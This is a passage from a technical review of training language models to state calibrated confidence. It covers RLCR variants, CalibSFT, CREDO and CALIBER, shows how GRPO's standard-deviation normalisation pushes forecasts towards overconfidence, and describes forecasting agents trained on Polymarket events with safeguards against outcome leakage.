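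*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* later reported a more favourable comparison on Qwen3-8B. After mathematics training, *Rewarding Doubt* had an ECE of 0.169 on mathematics and 0.240 on other subjects, while RLCR had 0.145 and 0.312. The two methods had nearly the same accuracy.

### Starting habits that slow the training

The same comparison may explain why RLCR helped Qwen3-8B less. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model writes, and Qwen3-8B rarely stated a confidence below 50% before training. The paper proves that the training signal for each number is proportional to how often the model writes it.

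Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model can write either 0.95 or 0.30 as its confidence. The lower number earns 0.42 more reward on average. If the model writes it half the time, the push towards it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.42, or about 0.11. If the model writes it 1% of the time, the push is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.42, about 25 times weaker.

After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's confidence still fell too little on harder tests. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a set of hard quantitative problems, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

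The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage before reinforcement learning that teaches a model to use the whole range of confidence. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between its own correctness and the question's success rate. They then drew equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1.

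| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, other subjects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

In mathematics, the supervised stage alone lowered the ECE as much as RLCR did, and on other subjects by more. But on those other subjects it made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, while RLCR made it better. The paper's training curves show no rise in AUROC under RLCR, which its researchers attribute to the narrow starting range. Yet in the final results AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.824, so the narrow range can't have blocked learning altogether.

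### The cost of writing confidence as a number

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* criticises RLCR and most related methods for having the model sample its confidence as text, which adds noise. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, a model that writes 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half has the right average confidence, but its expected Brier penalty is 0.04 higher than if it always wrote 0.7. Sampling also weakens the training signal, because the reward shows how good the sampled number was but not whether a higher or lower one would have been better.

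CREDO, the paper's alternative, reserves two tokens in the model's vocabulary and defines confidence as the first token's share of their combined probability. Training directly reduces the squared error of this value. In mathematics, RLCR's stated confidences allowed 15 usable thresholds for deciding which answers to accept, while CREDO's allowed 372.

To remove the noise, the researchers averaged over all the numbers the trained RLCR model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. This raised its AUROC in mathematics from 0.831 to 0.852 but left its ECE about the same, at 0.163 compared with 0.159. They conclude that the training signal matters as well. CREDO's calibration comes from a supervised loss on right and wrong answers, while reinforcement learning still trains the answers and the written analysis. CREDO requires access to token probabilities, which a user who sees only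 the text doesn't have.

### Scoring this answer or the question's success rate

RLCR scores confidence against the correctness of the answer just given. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right target depends on when the model states its confidence. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time, but one attempt contains a slip that cuts its chance of being right to 20%. The best estimate is 60% before the attempt and 20% after it, but a reward based on the question's success rate would still favour 60% after the attempt.

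Their method therefore asks the model for its confidence twice. The first number, stated before any reasoning, is scored against the share of correct answers among all sampled responses to the question. The second is scored against whether that response's answer is correct. Both scores use squared error, and a correct answer earns a separate reward.

Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere on Big-Math problems. On held-out problems, the ECE of the second number was 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR under the same conditions, and the AUROC was 0.806 compared with 0.753. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the ECE hardly differed, at 0.022 and 0.029. These figures may slightly overstate how well all the methods perform, because they used the same held-out problems to choose which stage of each training run to report.

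To test the argument directly, they swapped the two targets. The swap made little difference to the smaller model's ECE in mathematics but raised both models' ECE on every outside test. On TriviaQA, for example, the smaller model's ECE rose from 0.082 to 0.128.

Their other results support the argument less clearly. When the smaller model stated its confidence only once, after answering, scoring that confidence against the question's success rate gave an ECE of 0.079, compared with 0.092 for scoring it against the answer. For the larger model, scoring against the answer gave the lower ECE. The success rate is a less specific but less noisy target, which may help some models more than others.

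When the researchers trained everything together from the start, the first number soon collapsed to a few values, so they had to spend the first 400 of the smaller model's 500 training steps on that number alone.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

According to the theorem, a model that maximises the RLCR reward loses no accuracy, but training may not reach that maximum. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. After 120 steps, the model trained with RLCR had an average accuracy on five tests 9.9 points lower than a model trained only for correctness. They attribute the gap to learning answers and confidence with the same weights.

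Other researchers have found smaller effects on accuracy for questions similar to the training questions. Compared with correctness-only training, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in the main experiments of Damani and colleagues and in both models that Finlay and colleagues trained. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in mathematics and 2.8 in programming. In the experiments with CalibSFT, RLCR raised accuracy in mathematics by about 1 point. Three of these five papers used Qwen3-8B and similar mathematics problems, so the size of the effect seems to depend on details of the training.

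The effect on accuracy varied more outside the training domain. Damani and colleagues found that, compared with correctness-only training, RLCR raised the average accuracy of their HotpotQA-trained model by 2.3 points but lowered that of their Big-Math model by 1.6 points. The larger model that Finlay and colleagues trained answered 42.8% of the GPQA questions correctly with RLCR, compared with 59.9% after correctness-only training.

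Ni and colleagues avoid any loss by leaving the language model's training unchanged. They use the same right and wrong responses to train a small separate network, which estimates confidence from the model's internal state as it answers. The network's ECE on the five tests was 0.096, slightly below RLCR's 0.105, and its AUROC was 0.896, compared with 0.857 for RLCR. But the language model's own stated confidence doesn't improve, and using the network's estimate requires access to the model's internal state.

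## The same reward under different reinforcement algorithms

Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets the highest average reward by reporting its honest probability, but the training algorithm has to estimate that average from a few sampled responses. If the estimate is biased, training can push the model away from its honest probability. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models on the same reward with four reinforcement learning algorithms. Three produced well-calibrated forecasts, while standard GRPO made the models extremely overconfident.

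### Forecasting uncertain outcomes

Each question asked for the probability that something would happen. If the model stated q, its reward was log q when the event happened and log(1 − q) when it didn't. The model stated only a probability, so it couldn't increase this reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

All four algorithms make a response more likely when its reward beats a baseline. The adjusted reward is the response's advantage, and the algorithms calculate it differently:

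- PPO subtracts its critic's prediction of the reward.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same question.
- GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
- The fourth version is GRPO without the division.

The first experiment used 10,000 invented questions in 20 categories. Each category had a true probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, a set of adjustable numbers determined the forecast for each category, between 1% and 99%.

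In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real laboratory work. Biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how the cells changed. Each question named one of these genes and 15 marker genes that describe a feature of the cell. The model estimated how likely it was that reducing that gene's activity would strongly affect the feature. The test questions were about genes that did not appear in training.

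| Algorithm | ECE, invented questions | AUROC | Accuracy | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Here ECE compares the stated probabilities with how often the events happened, and accuracy is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. On the invented questions, GRPO learned to state 99% for every category above 50% and 1% for every category below it. The more likely outcome occurred 75.1% of the time, so the ECE in the table is 0.99 − 0.751 = 0.239. Accuracy doesn't reveal this overconfidence because it counts forecasts of 55% and 99% the same.

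In the gene experiment, GRPO's reward on validation questions began to fall early in training. The overconfident model therefore earned less, as Leo Gao's argument implies, but GRPO kept making it more overconfident. Gao's argument is about which behaviour earns the most reward, and he assumes that training moves towards that behaviour.

Bereket and Leskovec also checked whether clipping, which limits the size of each update, contributed to the overconfidence. On the invented questions, GRPO's ECE was 0.239 with or without clipping, and the other algorithms' ECE never exceeded 0.008.

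The good calibration in the gene experiment applies to a set of questions in which half the changes had strong effects. Strong effects are much rarer in the original data, so the same forecasts would probably be too high in an ordinary experiment.

### How division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence

All the responses in a group are forecasts of the same event, so they share one outcome. Suppose the event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the forecasts are 70% while the other half are 90%.

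| Outcome | Reward for stating 70% | Reward for stating 90% | Advantage of 90%, no division | Advantage of 90%, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (70% of the time) | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| Doesn't happen (30%) | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the 90% forecast has a negative average advantage, so training makes it less common. It gains a little when the event happens and loses much more when it doesn't. The rewards are also further apart when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by their spread makes the loss and the gain the same size. Then only the frequency of each outcome matters, and the 90% forecast has a positive advantage seven times out of ten. He and colleagues found the same effect with penalties for wrong answers.

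To write this generally, let p be the true probability and r(q, 1) and r(q, 0) the rewards for stating q when the event does and doesn't happen. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the group's average rewards in the two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ their standard deviations. The true advantage of stating q is

p · (r(q, 1) − μ₁) + (1 − p) · (r(q, 0) − μ₀)

In a large group, GRPO's division changes this to approximately

(p/σ₁) · (r(q, 1) − μ₁) + ((1 − p)/σ₀) · (r(q, 0) − μ₀)

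The second expression favours the same forecasts as the first would if the odds of the event were p/(1 − p) multiplied by σ₀/σ₁. When the forecasts are close to some value c, a small change in a forecast changes its log reward in proportion to 1/c if the event happens and 1/(1 − c) if it doesn't. The ratio σ₀/σ₁ is therefore about c/(1 − c), and the training pushes towards the odds

p/(1 − p) × c/(1 − c)

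For an event with a true probability of 70%, this gives a moving target.

| Where the forecasts cluster | Where training pushes them |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 84% | 93% |
| 93% | 97% |

A model that reaches the right forecast doesn't stay there. If an event's true probability is above 50%, the target rises as the model becomes more confident. If it is below 50%, the forecasts move towards zero. Bereket and Leskovec saw the same feedback in simulated groups of 1,000 forecasts. There was almost no bias when the forecasts were spread evenly from 1% to 99%, but bias appeared as they concentrated near 70% and grew as they became overconfident.

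Replacing the log score with the Brier score doesn't help. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias in simulations with the Brier score, and suspected that it affects strictly proper scoring rules in general. For closely clustered forecasts, this follows from the definition of a proper rule. Stating c must be best when c is the true probability, so the slopes of the two rewards must satisfy

c · r′(c, 1) + (1 − c) · r′(c, 0) = 0

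The slopes, and therefore the spreads, always have the ratio c/(1 − c) for any smooth proper rule.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards is less harmful when a question has a fixed answer and the reward depends only on correctness. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO then maximises an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer, so the division changes how much each question counts but not which answer is best. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division made little difference with noise-free rewards of this kind but improved results with noisy scores from a reward model.

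The same bias could affect a model that states confidence in its own answers. If all its responses to a question give the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, just as forecasts of one event share an outcome. Damani and colleagues avoided this by leaving out the division when they trained with RLCR.

Subtracting the group's average causes a different problem when the reward for one response depends on the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, trained a model to reproduce the distribution of people's answers to opinion questions. The reward depended on whether responses in the group matched. With two responses per question and no division, the model trained with GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected algorithm reduced the error to 0.08. Ordinary Brier and log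 scores don't have this problem, because they depend only on the response's own forecast and the outcome.

### Forecasts with more than two outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with any number of possible outcomes. If outcome k has true probability pₖ, and σₖ is the spread of the group's rewards when k occurs, then training with the division pushes the forecast towards

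(pₖ/σₖ) / Σ (pⱼ/σⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. (GRPO also adds a small constant to each σ to avoid dividing by zero.) The proof covers large groups whose forecasts all use the same evidence. The target equals the true probabilities only if all the spreads are equal. If likelier outcomes have smaller spreads, the division makes the forecast more extreme, but it can also do the opposite. In the two-outcome case, if a model's forecasts cluster at 30% for an event with a true probability of 70%, the target is only 50%.

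Dividing by the spread of the rewards can also favour the wrong outcome. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their rewards have spreads of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The targets are then about 38%, 46% and 15%, which puts the second outcome ahead of the first even though it is less likely.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, with and without the division. They did this for two rewards, the Brier score and the log score. The table shows the Brier score on later events. For questions with several options, this score sums the squared errors over all the options, so it ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

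| Reward | Division | Brier score | Invalid forecasts, out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 13 |

Invalid forecasts received the worst score, 2, which explains about half the difference in the first pair but not the difference in the second. Without invalid forecasts, the first pair's scores would be about 0.71 and 0.67.

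Ye and colleagues then compared only forecasts that were valid in both runs and split the Brier score into parts. Most of the damage was to calibration rather than to the ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. The models trained with the division were more confident, but their accuracy was not significantly different. The distortion in these runs was therefore overconfidence, though the theory allows other outcomes.

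### Training on real events

The final AlphaBet agents use the Brier reward without the division. Each agent searches a news archive, reads articles, runs calculations and gives a probability for every option. Ye and colleagues trained them on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The agents forecast most events on several dates before the outcome and received a separate reward for each forecast.

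On 230 later events, the best agent improved the base model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. To test whether these gains came from finding better evidence or from judging it better, the researchers gave the trained and untrained models the same articles. The trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 lower. Articles found by the trained agent lowered the score by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Most of the improvement therefore came from better turning evidence into probabilities. The agent still did worse than the market, with an average log score about 0.40 lower.

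Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already removed the division for a similar reason in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with a Brier reward and gave it news headlines instead of letting it search. The training data combined 10,000 Polymarket questions with about 100,000 questions generated by a program.

With standard GRPO and no additional safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model gave zero probability to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. Extreme forecasts can be right, but a Brier reward should discourage a forecast of exactly zero for an event that could happen.

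The next table shows results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, all with two outcomes. The Brier score here runs from 0 to 1. The ReMax algorithm subtracts a learned baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Source of forecast | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
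| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained models had a lower ECE than the untrained model and o1. The difference between the two trained models is too small to matter, because the 95% confidence interval for ReMax runs from 0.041 to 0.082. Combining several forecasts may also have improved ReMax's calibration. When ReMax was trained on only the real questions, its single forecasts had an ECE of 0.067. No model matched the market on either measure.

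Another way to remove the noise from a single outcome is to reward forecasts for being close to the market price. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) does this with GRPO and a log score on 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions. Since the target price is fixed, a given forecast always gets the same reward, and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards wouldn't change which forecast is best. But a model trained this way also learns the market's errors. Bereket and Leskovec similarly object to training on ready-made probabilities, which may be unavailable and limit how precise the model's estimates can become.

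Some forecasting questions have no list of options, so the model must also name what will happen. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3 models on questions generated from news, using GRPO and a reward that combined correctness with a version of the Brier score. Rewarding correctness alone worsened calibration, while using only the Brier score made the models explore less on hard questions. According to *Curating the Future*, a later account of the same project, the combined reward improved accuracy and calibration on events between May and August 2025.

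### Keeping the outcome out of the evidence

Most forecasting training uses events that have already happened, so the result might be in the model's pretraining data or in a later article it finds. This leakage can make accuracy look better than it is. It can also damage calibration, because a model that often finds the result during training learns that near-certain forecasts are rewarded, which won't hold for events that haven't happened yet.

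Turtel and colleagues gave the model only headlines published before each forecast date and made sure that every test forecast came after the last training question had been settled. They kept only test questions whose original closing date had passed, because a question such as "Will this happen before June?" can settle early if the answer is yes, so early settlement may reveal the answer. They then used OpenAI's o3 to find and remove questions whose headlines contained later information, in case the search service had misdated an article.

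Training used each question only once, in chronological order. When questions were repeated, the model overfitted severely to the known outcomes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes the related risk that rewarding forecasts on a single outcome can teach a model to write reasoning that merely rationalises what happened.

Ye and colleagues chose a model released on 28 July 2025 and trained it on forecasts dated from August 2025 onwards, so it couldn't have memorised those outcomes in pretraining. The agent could search only a stored news archive, which returned articles dated no later than the forecast, though this limit relied on the articles' recorded dates. The researchers also removed cases in which the available evidence already revealed the result. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* left a wider margin, using only articles from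 at least a month before the outcome.

*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by training on questions that are still open, so no article the agent finds can reveal the outcome. The agent searches for evidence and makes a forecast, but it gets no reward until the event is settled.
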